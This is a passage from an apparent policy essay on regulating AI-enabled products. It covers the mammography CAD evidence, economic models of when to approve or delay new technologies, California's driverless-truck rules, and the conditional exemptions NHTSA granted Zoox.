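In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled. Devices with no reported clinical validation were more likely to have been recalled, which suggests the FDA might have caught some problems by asking for more evidence. But the software may not be to blame for all of them, since the recall rate was 12% for products that combined software with hardware and 2% for software sold by itself. Once the researchers took such differences into account, the link between recalls and missing information about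 clinical studies was weak and uncertain.

A recall usually doesn't reverse a clearance. The company may correct the software and go on selling it, while the FDA's finding of equivalence stands. Recalls can also come too late to keep a faulty device out of a chain of predicates. Half of the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study had been on the market for more than 458 days (about 15 months) before the recall, and a quarter of the predicates for the 2024 devices had been on the market for 1.2 years (about 14 months) or less. A company can therefore cite a device before its faults appear. This will not happen often, because only about one device in twenty was recalled.

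### Mammography software since 1998

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is the best test of lock-in because the FDA approved it in 1998, long enough ago for researchers to find out whether it worked. The software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, and a radiologist then decides whether they need further examination. The FDA approved it after promising studies on selected sets of mammograms, but these studies measured whether CAD could mark known cancers, which is easier than helping a radiologist who sees mostly healthy women.

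Approval alone did little to spread the software. In 2001, radiologists used CAD for less than 5% of American screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015).

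#### The studies of 2007 and 2015

The first large study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in everyday practice appeared in 2007. Joshua Fenton's team at the University of California, Davis analyzed 429,345 mammograms of 222,135 women, taken at 43 clinics in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted CAD during that time. Afterwards, their radiologists raised more false alarms and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%, but the cancer detection rate barely changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 per 1,000 mammograms. According to the National Cancer Institute, Fenton's team estimated that for each additional woman diagnosed because of CAD, 156 others were called back unnecessarily and 14 had unnecessary biopsies.

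This study had weaknesses. Only seven clinics had adopted CAD, they were still new to it, and only 156 of the women screened with it turned out to have cancer. The share of cancers that radiologists caught rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, which could have been chance or a real benefit that the study was too small to confirm.

Lehman and colleagues dealt with most of these problems. They studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, about 496,000 of them read with CAD, by 271 radiologists at 66 clinics. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with CAD and 87.3% without it, and they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. The 107 radiologists who used CAD for only some mammograms caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. They may have overlooked cancers that the software failed to mark. But Lehman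 and colleagues warned against making too much of this subgroup, and mammograms weren't randomly assigned to the two methods.

They also explained why CAD could do well in a laboratory and still be of little use. Even on the most optimistic assumptions, it would find one extra cancer per 1,000 women and add 2,000 to 4,000 false marks that a radiologist would have to dismiss. They estimated that CAD cost more than $400 million a year. Imaging Technology News (2015) reported that Fenton responded with an editorial arguing that Medicare should stop paying for it.

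Some of the evidence favored computer-aided detection (CAD). *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomized trial, concluded that one radiologist with CAD could be an alternative to two without it. This finding is useful where two people normally read each mammogram, as in much of Europe, but most American clinics used only one reader. According to AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, a study led by Gromet found that CAD also helped single readers, with only a small increase in the number of women called back.

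#### A lighter class, and then better software

The law allowed the FDA to withdraw the approval, after offering the company a hearing, if new information showed that the software was ineffective. Instead, in January 2020, the FDA moved CAD for mammograms from class III to class II. New products could then use the 510(k) process, though their makers had to show that the software improved radiologists' performance.

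The FDA relaxed the rules for this software even after two large studies found no benefit. It was deciding how much review such software needs, and an agency can know how to test a product even if earlier versions performed badly. The move therefore did not contradict the 1998 approval, which concerned a different question.

Newer software has done much better. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening supported by AI. The AI scored each mammogram for risk, and in most cases only one radiologist read it. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference could have been due to chance.

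| Study | Comparison | Cancers caught without software | Cancers caught with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team, 2007 | Seven clinics before and after adopting CAD | 80.4% | 84.0%, possibly by chance |
| Lehman and colleagues, 2015 | Mammograms read without and with CAD | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Gommers and colleagues, 2026 | Two radiologists, or radiologists supported by newer AI | 73.8% | 80.5% |

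The percentages can be compared only within each row. The American studies counted cancers diagnosed within a year of the mammogram, but the Swedish trial followed women for longer, so missed cancers had more time to appear.

The Swedish trial tested a later version of Transpara, the program the FDA had cleared as equivalent to one for wrist fractures. A strange predicate is therefore a poor guide to whether a product works. But the trial does not show that the FDA's reasoning in 2018 was sound, because it came years later and tested a newer version.

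#### Error or patience?

The case for patience is that the technology improved. Early products disappointed, but the FDA did not give up on the whole category, and some later products proved valuable. The evidence against CAD was also mixed until at least 2015. Withdrawing the approval in 2007, based on evidence from seven clinics, would have been hard to defend.

But developing better software did not require clinics to use the old software on most American women. The Swedish trial tested a different generation of software in another country, so its result is not evidence in favor of the programs that Lehman and colleagues studied. Those programs led to unnecessary biopsies, and if CAD already cost $400 million a year in 2007, it cost about $3.2 billion over the eight years between the two American studies.

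Medicare's decision to pay more for CAD seems a bigger mistake than the FDA's decision to approve it. For three years after the approval, most clinics ignored CAD. The higher payment gave them a reason to buy it before anyone had good evidence from everyday practice, and once they had bought it, they had equipment and income to protect. The FDA's decision to leave the approval alone looks more reasonable, at least until 2015. After that it is harder to defend, because the largest study had found no benefit from the software clinics were using.

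## Deciding early or waiting

Radiologists were already using the first mammography software on most American screening mammograms by the time researchers knew how it performed in ordinary clinics. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this kind of problem, which scholars call Collingridge's dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. A government can change a technology's course cheaply while it is new, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing course is slow and expensive.

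In this dilemma, which mistake an agency should risk depends on how much it would learn by waiting and how hard it would be to undo a permission. Economists were already working on this problem in 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible projects such as building on wild land. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build next year, but can't restore the wilderness after building. So if the owner expects to know more next year, a benefit on average shouldn't be enough to justify building now. Option value is the value of keeping such a choice open until more is known.

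### One product over two years

Suppose an agency must decide about a product that will be obsolete in two years. If the product is safe, it brings society $10 million in benefits a year. If it is unsafe, it causes a net loss of $30 million a year. The agency thinks there is a 20% chance that it is unsafe. On average, then, a year of use yields 0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $30 million = $2 million.

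If the agency permits the product permanently, it can expect 2 each year, or 4 over the two years. If it waits a year, it gets nothing in the first year. If it has learned nothing by the second year, it faces the same odds and can expect 2. If it has learned whether the product is safe, it permits the product only if it is safe, and can expect 0.8 × 10 = 8.

The agency might also permit the product at once but keep the power to revoke permission. If a year of use shows whether the product does more good than harm, the expected value is 2 in the first year and 8 in the second.

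| Decision | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit for good | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Permit, learn the truth from use, revoke if unsafe | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The option value here is 6, the difference between 8 and 2 in the second year. It comes entirely from avoiding a 20% chance of losing 30. Waiting gives up the 2 that the product would have earned on average in its first year, so it is worthwhile only if the agency learns something.

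The example has so far assumed that revoking a permission causes no loss. If revoking causes a loss of 10, the agency has a 20% chance of incurring it, so the last row falls from 10 to 8 and ties with waiting. If the loss is 20, the last row falls to 6 and waiting is better again. If the loss is more than 30, the agency won't revoke even when it knows the product is unsafe, because one more bad year would be a smaller loss. The permission is then permanent in practice and worth only 4. The same lock-in can follow when hospitals organize their work around a program or when later devices cite it as a predicate.

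Waiting isn't always better when a permission is hard to revoke, however. If the agency could learn nothing by waiting, permitting the product would still be better, since even a permission it can never revoke is worth 4, compared with 2 for waiting.

Real permissions differ widely in how easily regulators can withdraw them. California's DMV stopped Cruise's driverless cars in a day, so its permits are close to the last row of the table. Since the ruling on ReGen's knee mesh, the FDA can't simply rescind a device's clearance, so a clearance is closer to the first row, although a recall can fix some faults. Other things being equal, the FDA has more reason than the DMV to insist on evidence before it clears a device.

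### Learning from the passage of time

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI across a whole economy. In its model, every industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, some of the industries that have switched can't switch back, and the damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

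Society learns about the danger as years pass without a disaster. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Out of 1,000 possible futures, 200 contain a disaster. After 20 years, it has struck in about 126 of these, which leaves 74 futures in which it is still to come and 800 in which it never will. If nothing has gone wrong by then, the chance that a disaster is coming has fallen to 74 in 874, or about 8%. After 40 years without a disaster, it is about 3%.

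The best policy in the model lets the industries with the least potential for damage switch first and the others follow as the danger recedes. Acemoglu and Lensman assumed that half the industries that switch would be stuck with the new technology after a disaster, and that the yearly damage would be one to five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

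Faster growth in a technology's capabilities can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. The damage it could do also grows faster, and the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay loses little. This result depends on damages being large. When they are smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason for faster adoption.

Unregulated companies would adopt AI too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI disinformation could be terrible for democracy but profitable for a social media company, so an industry that should adopt AI last might adopt it first. A single tax on all use of AI would slow adoption in every industry without changing that order. The regulator could do better by setting a separate tax for each industry. If it can't, it could keep the most dangerous industries from using AI until enough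 time has passed without trouble.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that society can learn about a technology without anyone using it. Acemoglu and Lensman made this assumption for simplicity and defended it by saying that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, though they also wrote that early use in a few industries might teach more. Early use clearly does teach more about some products. Because thousands of people had been driving with Autopilot, NHTSA learned that drivers could keep their hands on the wheel and still fail to react.

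The 40 and 60 years are also no guide to how fast AI should spread. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, and its advantage grows by only about 0.6% or 1.8% a year. There is little to lose by waiting at first, so it isn't surprising that waiting is the best choice in the model.

### Learning from use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) shows how much depends on that assumption. Its model has two periods, and a regulator chooses how widely people may use AI in the first. If the AI is harmful, the chance of finding out equals the share of possible use that the regulator allowed, so it is zero if nobody uses the AI.

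Being able to reverse a decision favors deciding early, sometimes even when the regulator expects the product to do more harm than good. If the chance that the product in the table is unsafe were 30%, its expected yield would be 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 a year, so permitting it permanently would lose 4 over the two years. Permitting it for a year and then revoking permission if it proves unsafe yields an expected −2 in the first year and 0.7 × 10 = 7 in the second, for a total of 5. The trial is worth running as long as the chance that the product is unsafe is below 40%.

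If the regulator can't take back what it has allowed, the best choice may be to allow only some use. The table shows three choices, again assuming a 20% chance of danger, and that whoever gets the product in the first year keeps it in the second.

| Share of users allowed in year 1 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Two thirds | 1.3 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| All | 2 | 2 | 4 |

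The best share to allow for this product is two thirds. The regulator then has a good chance of discovering the danger while it can still protect the remaining third. Allowing everyone would show for certain whether the product is dangerous, but would leave nobody to protect. So when decisions are irreversible, a regulator inclined to approve should slow down in order to learn, and one mildly inclined to refuse may have a reason to start small.

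Gans also points out that preparing for harm can partly replace learning about it. If better safeguards cut the loss from an unsafe product from 30 a year to 10, permitting the product permanently yields 12 over two years, and permitting it with the power to revoke yields 14. Learning whether the product is safe then adds only 2, compared with 6 without the better safeguards. Waiting a year is no longer worthwhile, because it still yields at most 8, less than permitting the product permanently.

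The model overstates how easily people learn from use, because it assumes that one year of full use always reveals the truth. American radiologists used computer-aided detection for years without learning how little it helped, because finding out required comparing mammograms read with and without it. A regulator that permits a product in order to learn from it has to arrange for someone to collect the data. Gans accepts that learning from use can be imperfect, and doesn't try to settle whether it is generally more accurate than laboratory tests.

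A limited trial is an obvious compromise, and *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) recommends something like it. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm at once or must test it in a sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After the experiment, the regulator decides whether the developer may release the algorithm to the public or must withdraw it.

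In the model, people disagree about how dangerous an algorithm is, and the regulator can't observe what developers expect. Simply taxing the expected harm doesn't work, because two developers with equally risky products and the same tax bill may act differently if one is more hopeful than the other. Deciding in two stages avoids this problem and, in the model, leads to the best outcome for society.

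In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) made a different recommendation. They found that approval or testing requirements were not enough by themselves, and proposed combining mandatory testing with developer liability for harm. Gans observed that the tests in that version need no real adoption and can be as small as the regulator likes. That is convenient if a small test can reveal the effects of wide use, which is doubtful for products whose effects depend on habit. A driver who tries Autopilot for a week under supervision may stay alert, yet stop watching the road after a year of uneventful commuting.

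### A speed limit that moves

Regulators learn about most products in both ways, because some dangers appear only when many people use a product, and others only after enough time has passed, however many people use it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning in one model. In the model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The company knows at least as much about the danger as the regulator does. But it cares less than the regulator about harm to others, or stands to gain more if things go well, so it tends to be too eager to scale up.

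The regulator has a harder task here than in the other models because it doesn't know what the company will learn or how fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore looked for the rule that does best in the worst case. They found that this rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may go in each period and changes as the regulator learns more. The cap follows the path the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information.

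For example, a city might cap a robotaxi company at 100 cars in the first year and plan to allow 500 in the second if the crash data are good. If the data are bad or too sparse to judge, the cap stays at 100. The company is always free to run fewer cars. It might decide to stay at 60 because its own recordings show near misses that the city hasn't seen. The city doesn't need to know the reason, because the company is more eager to expand than the city is, so anything that makes the company slow down would also have made the city want to.

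Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that this is the only such rule that the regulator would still want to follow later without having bound itself in advance. That makes the rule attractive, because agencies are often tempted to change course. But the proof applies only to a regulator whose aims stay the same, so officials appointed after an election might not keep the cap.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that nothing can ever be scaled back. That may be close to true for some uses of AI. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even if it became clear that pupils were learning less. But robotaxis can be scaled back. San Francisco asked for driverless fleets to grow in steps, which is close to a limit on how fast they expand, but such a limit is less useful when fleets can easily be cut. The DMV was able to halve Cruise's fleet within days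 of two collisions.

The model also gives the form of the limit but not its level. To set the level, the regulator needs an estimate of the danger. According to *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), which examined an earlier version of the problem, experts' and forecasters' estimates of the most extreme risks from AI differ by a factor of about 100 between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Even a twofold difference would matter in the worked example, where permitting the product permanently gains 4 if the chance of danger is 20% but loses 12 if it is 40%.

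### Why waiting isn't neutral

In the worked example, nobody uses the product while the agency waits. This is generally true of a new kind of medical device too, but people keep using driving software while NHTSA waits. Tesla's Autopilot recall covered more than 40 times as many cars as NHTSA's first investigation had. A software update made the recall fairly cheap, but correcting a fault in the cars' cameras or sensors would have been far more expensive by then.

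Option value can be an argument for stepping in early when products are already spreading. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) argue in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that the case for strong intervention may weaken over time, even as the evidence improves. They compare such intervention to closing borders in a pandemic, which does the most good at the start, when little is known, and may achieve nothing once the disease is everywhere.

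The comparison fits some AI products better than others. A faulty program for reading X-rays harms patients at the hospitals that use it, but the fault doesn't spread between hospitals like an infection. However, many companies now build their products on the same few large models. A defect in one of those models could appear at once in every product built on it, and a regulator that waited for each product to cause harm would act too late on all of them.

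Regulators who step in early risk writing a rule that fits the technology of the moment too closely. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations to train it. Lawmakers chose a threshold of this kind when bigger training runs were the main source of progress. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were already finding other ways to improve their models, such as letting them compute for longer before they answer. A threshold based on training can miss these improvements. The Act also requires the European Commission to keep the criteria up to date, which limits the damage only if the Commission does so.

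Delay also harms people when the product is good. At the rates in the Swedish mammography trial, screening with AI would catch 67 more of every 1,000 cancers than screening without it. If an agency delayed such software for a year, some of those 67 patients would start treatment later. Delaying driverless cars would also harm people if the cars cause as few injuries as the industry's reviews suggest. In the worked example, waiting is the right choice when it reveals whether the product is safe and revoking approval is expensive, but four times out of five it keeps a safe product from people for a year.

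The victims of delay are hard to see. The case of the pedestrian whom a Cruise car dragged along a San Francisco street was widely reported, but nobody can name a person whom a driverless car would have spared. Officials may therefore be too cautious, since they are more likely to be blamed for what they allow than for what they hold back. There is also a bias toward approval, because companies that want it can hire lawyers and file petitions, as Harrison.ai did. And harm from an approved product can be as hard to see as harm from delay. A woman who had an unnecessary biopsy because of computer-aided detection probably never learned that the software was the reason.

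### California's ban on heavy driverless trucks

A ban that seems to put off a decision can be as much of an early commitment as a permit if it is slow to undo. California's DMV first allowed companies to test autonomous vehicles in 2014, with a driver on board. It allowed testing without a driver in 2018 and allowed light autonomous trucks on the roads in 2019. Throughout, its rules barred autonomous vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more, which includes every big rig, even from tests with a driver behind the wheel.

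Companies tested their trucks in other states instead. In its *Notice of Proposed Action* (2025), the DMV named Texas, Arizona and Arkansas, and wrote that California was the only state whose regulations explicitly prohibited such trucks.

Some supporters of the ban wanted to make it more permanent. Labor groups backed bills to restrict or ban driverless trucks, according to FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one in 2023, and Smart Cities Dive reported that he later rejected a second, which would have required a human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles. The DMV's own ban stayed in force after the vetoes, but the department was still free to lift it. If either bill had become law, the DMV would have had to wait for the legislature to change the law.

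Even so, lifting the ban took a long time. The DMV held workshops in 2023 and published a draft on August 30, 2024. It made a formal proposal in April 2025, held a hearing that June, and revised the text twice. The state's Office of Administrative Law approved the new rules 20 months after the first draft, on April 28, 2026, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Milestones*.

In the worked example, waiting is worth 8 only if the agency can permit the product as soon as it learns that the product is safe. If it needs the whole second year to lift its own ban, waiting is worth nothing, and even permitting the product permanently would have been better. The DMV made good use of part of those 20 months, correcting several provisions in response to comments from companies and others. But an agency that bans a product temporarily should account for the time it will need to change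 the rule.

#### What the DMV knew when it lifted the ban

The DMV didn't justify the change with evidence that heavy driverless trucks are safe. Its notice described the testing in other states as a new use of the technology that had emerged since the earlier rules, but gave no figures on how those trucks had performed. In the line-by-line *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025), the DMV explained deleting the ban only by saying that this would remove the prohibition. The DMV described its general approach since 2014 as "incremental".

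This is weak evidence of regulatory learning. The DMV had learned that companies were able to test such trucks and wanted to, not that the trucks were safe enough. A change of government doesn't explain the reversal either, because Newsom was governor from the first workshops to the final approval.

The DMV replaced a general ban with a demand for evidence from each company. A manufacturer must first test with a safety driver, then without one, and only then apply to put its trucks into regular service. It must complete 500,000 miles of testing at each stage, ten times as many as for a car, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement* (2026). It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. Lifting the ban therefore didn't put any driverless trucks on the road that day.

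Under the 2025 proposal, up to 400,000 of the miles at each stage could come from other states, provided the company submitted a summary of its collisions and other incidents there. Evidence from Texas or Arizona could therefore affect a decision in California. The remaining 100,000 miles had to be driven in the part of California where the company planned to operate.

A single state can sensibly wait while others go first, but this stops working if they all wait. California could hope to learn during its ban because other states were letting companies use the trucks. If every state had banned them, a year of waiting would have taught regulators much less, and California would have been closer to the second row of the first table than to the third.

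California could still have learned more by allowing a few heavy trucks with safety drivers on selected freeways years earlier. This carried some risk, because a loaded truck can do far more damage than a car. But a trained driver would have been ready to take over, and the DMV could have ended the tests quickly. Permission would have been easy to revoke and use would have been informative, the conditions that favor an early trial in the worked example.

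The DMV kept some narrower bans. Household movers can't use heavy autonomous trucks, and the trucks may not carry oversize loads or bulk liquids. Because local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less often run past homes and schools, the trucks may use them only on a direct route to a place such as a warehouse or fueling station.

The California DMV narrowed two of its planned bans before the rules became final, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026). The ban on hazardous materials now covers only loads that need a warning placard, so a truck can carry ordinary household cleaners. The DMV had also planned to ban passengers from all autonomous vehicles above the old weight limit, but it exempted small buses that public bodies or universities run or help to run. It wrote in 2025 that it might revisit the remaining bans as the technology progressed, but it did not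 set a date or say what evidence would persuade it.

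## Decisions built to be revised

California's DMV may later change its remaining bans on driverless trucks. An agency in this position can make its decision provisional by stating in advance when it will reopen the question, what evidence it will use, and who will decide.

Suppose a city lets a company run 50 delivery robots on its sidewalks for a year. The city announces that its transport department will review the permit in the tenth month, and will extend it if the robots have injured no more than two people per 100,000 trips. This permit is provisional, but it is still specific and enforceable. The company knows what it may do today, which it wouldn't if the city allowed robots "where appropriate", and the city can act if the company runs a fifty-first robot. A ban can also be provisional, if the city says when it will review the ban and what would lead it to allow robots.

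A permission isn't necessarily provisional just because an agency can revoke it. The DMV suspended Cruise's permits in a day, but it did so in response to a crash rather than as part of a planned review. A planned review makes officials look at the evidence even when nothing has gone wrong in public.

### Zoox certifies a car without a brake pedal

Amazon's Zoox shows how an agency can reach a provisional decision indirectly. On June 30, 2022, Zoox certified that its vehicle met every federal safety standard, according to NHTSA (2023). The vehicle drives equally well in either direction, its passengers face each other, and nobody inside can drive it. Zoox could have asked for an exemption, but NHTSA had never granted one for an autonomous passenger vehicle, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025) noted.

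NHTSA ordered Zoox to explain its certification in September 2022 and opened a formal inquiry the following March. One question was whether the company had relied on "unilaterally developed test procedures", according to Reuters' *U.S. opens probe into Amazon's Zoox robotaxi self-certification* (2023).

In 2024, three NHTSA employees inspected a Zoox vehicle at a company facility in Las Vegas. Their report, which NHTSA sent to Zoox that December, listed "apparent noncompliances" with eight standards. The vehicle had no brake pedal, rearview mirrors, windshield wipers or defoggers. It also had no steering wheel, but NHTSA had changed the relevant standards in 2022 to allow that. NHTSA didn't publish the report, but the Washington Post obtained it from California officials.

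Zoox replied that this equipment makes sense only for human drivers. That is a good answer about mirrors, which its software doesn't use, but it doesn't address another finding, that the windshields were not made of the required type of glass. The glass could matter in a crash whoever is driving. Michael Brooks, who heads the Center for Auto Safety, told the Post that this mistake raised the question of what else only a crash test would reveal.

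### The exemption that closed the inquiry

Findings like these can lead to a recall, but this dispute ended with an exemption. In April 2025, NHTSA extended its exemptions for research and demonstrations, previously limited to imports, to vehicles built in the United States. Zoox applied on June 5. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), Zoox maintained that it had certified the vehicles in good faith and wrote that it was applying "in order to resolve this matter". It expected to keep its robotaxis on the road in the meantime and expected the exemption to settle the concerns behind the inquiry.

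On August 4, NHTSA granted the exemption and closed the inquiry, which by then covered 64 vehicles. The closing document, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), gives the exemption as the reason.

The government had changed since December, and the new one wanted to remove barriers to autonomous vehicles. The exemption program had also changed and now accepted American cars. NHTSA cited no new information about the cars as a reason for changing its mind, so this was not regulatory learning of the kind seen in most of the Autopilot case. In NHTSA's announcement, the transportation secretary presented the exemption as part of a race with China.

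Strictly speaking, NHTSA didn't reverse itself either. In December 2024 it addressed whether the cars met the standards, and in August 2025 it decided whether they could operate without meeting them. It kept to its reading of the standards and made Zoox remove or cover every statement that the cars complied. Zoox never conceded that it had been wrong, so the exemption ended the dispute without settling who was right.

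A settlement like this may encourage other companies to certify first and negotiate later. Phil Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, described Zoox's strategy as "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". Waymo, by contrast, had kept the human controls in its cars because the law required them. Still, three years after certifying its vehicle, Zoox had to accept a permit that did not allow it to keep any fares.

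The permit was also much better designed for learning than the certification had been. Among the 28 conditions that NHTSA (2025) set were these:

- Zoox could run no more than 50 of the cars at once until it had reported on a full month of operation, supplied certain metrics and met with the agency;
- it had to report crashes and injuries within one business day, and other incidents, such as a car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes, within five;
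- every month, it had to report each time the software switched off unexpectedly, needed unplanned human input, braked very hard or lost its connection to the operations center for more than 15 seconds;
- the cars could not operate in heavy rain, snow, thick fog or winds above 25 miles per hour.

The permission expired after a year, and NHTSA could change or revoke it sooner, so it was clear who would revisit the decision and by when. It was less clear what evidence would lead NHTSA to change it. In the published text, NHTSA specified what Zoox had to report but not how many crashes or stuck cars would be too many. Before going beyond 50 cars, Zoox only had to give "reasonable" consideration to NHTSA's feedback, which is a weak condition. NHTSA blacked out the description of the metrics because Zoox had requested confidentiality, so outsiders can't tell whether the metrics included a threshold.

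### Permission to charge fares

Zoox also applied for a commercial exemption. In September 2025, NHTSA announced that it had received the application and had "not yet reached any conclusion" on it (NHTSA, *Zoox, Inc.– Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption*, 2025). The following March, NHTSA (2026) asked for public comment on whether to grant the exemption and on what terms. The exemption took effect on July 31, 2026, four days before the demonstration permit expired.

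NHTSA (2026) exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| No. 103 | Defrosting and defogging the windshield |
| No. 104 | Wiping and washing the windshield |
| No. 108 | Lamps and reflectors |
| No. 111 | Rear visibility |
| No. 135 | Brakes |
| No. 201 | Protecting occupants who hit the interior |
| No. 205 | Window glass |
| No. 208 | Protecting occupants in a crash |

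The legal ground was that these requirements would keep Zoox from selling or commercially deploying a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that complies. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, told Reuters that the vehicle's systems exceeded the standards, but that the agency still wanted to make sure the driving system would "operate appropriately", Carrier Management reported. The agency had some reason for caution, since Zoox had recalled its fleet of 105 vehicles that same month because the software might not detect heavy smoke.

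NHTSA dealt with this uncertainty by splitting the decision in two. It had rarely attached conditions to such exemptions before, and any it did attach stayed the same for the life of the vehicle. In a June 2025 letter, NHTSA (2025) complained that applying "a static set of conditions to a dynamic technology" had slowed its reviews of driverless vehicles. Officials had to anticipate everything a vehicle might later do before they could approve what it currently did.

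Under the new approach, the exemption contains a lasting condition that keeps the vehicles under NHTSA's oversight. The detailed terms are in a separate document called an operational authorization, which NHTSA can replace without granting a new exemption. Suppose the first authorization lets a company operate in one city in dry weather. After six months of good reports, the company asks to operate in rain too, and NHTSA issues a second authorization that allows it. If the cars then handle wet roads badly, NHTSA can go back to the narrower terms. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that terms may need to change as the technology does "or as safety issues arise".

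This is close to the adaptive speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo derived, except that NHTSA can tighten the limit as well as relax it.

*NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, summarizes the main terms for Zoox. Trained remote assistants must be available at all times, and the cars may not run in bad weather. Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases, report monthly on events such as lane departures, traffic citations and the software switching off, and supply data and video after a crash. NHTSA can order every car to stop if it sees an imminent danger. Zoox must also publish maps of where it operates and keep its remote operators in the United States.

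According to Baker Donelson, NHTSA said it wants the reports partly to help it write a national standard for driving software. So even if Zoox's terms never change, evidence from its cars could affect what NHTSA later requires of other companies.

#### What ends after two years

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* explains that the two-year limit applies only to manufacturing. A car that Zoox builds in the second year can stay in service for the rest of its life under the terms of the exemption. If Zoox built all 2,500 cars allowed each year, all 5,000 could still be carrying passengers long after July 2028.

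To take those cars off the road, NHTSA would have to use its powers over the authorization or terminate the exemption. NHTSA can terminate the exemption if the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the aims of the safety law, or if it was based on false or misleading information. Anyone can petition for termination. But "public interest" is a broad standard, so neither Zoox nor its critics can calculate how bad a safety record would have to be for NHTSA to terminate the exemption.

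### Approving changes to a medical device in advance

The FDA builds revision into its decisions differently. Until recently, it typically cleared AI software only if the algorithm was "locked", meaning that it always gave the same output for the same input. Companies generally needed a new clearance if retraining the software on new data significantly changed its performance. This gave the FDA a stable product to judge but gave companies a reason not to improve a mediocre algorithm.

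In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed letting companies describe future changes in their first application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve such plans in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI software two years later. A predetermined change control plan has three parts:

1. a description of the specific modifications the company intends to make;
2. a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests, the results the new version must achieve and how the company will release it;
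3. an assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples in 2019 was software that monitors intensive care patients' heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. In the example, the manufacturer plans to reduce false alarms without missing more real emergencies.

Suppose the cleared version catches 90% of emergencies and raises ten false alarms a day in a typical unit. The plan allows a retrained version only if it raises fewer false alarms and still catches at least 90% of emergencies on data the developers have not used for training. The company could release a version with six false alarms that catches 91% without a new review, but not one with four false alarms that catches 87%, even though nurses might prefer it. Using the software to predict emergencies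 15 minutes ahead would also require a new review, because the plan did not include that use.

A plan like this states the required evidence far more precisely than Zoox's permit did. But the company runs the tests and decides whether the new version has passed, and the FDA usually sees the results only if it inspects the company or asks for them. The plan allows for better versions of the product, but the FDA has not promised to reconsider its original clearance. If that clearance was a mistake, correcting it is as difficult as it was for ReGen's knee mesh.

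Congress limited the effect of these plans on later devices. When another company uses the software as a predicate, it must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version the first company later modified under its plan. Otherwise, a chain of predicates could rest on versions the FDA had never reviewed.

#### The pilot that the FDA ended

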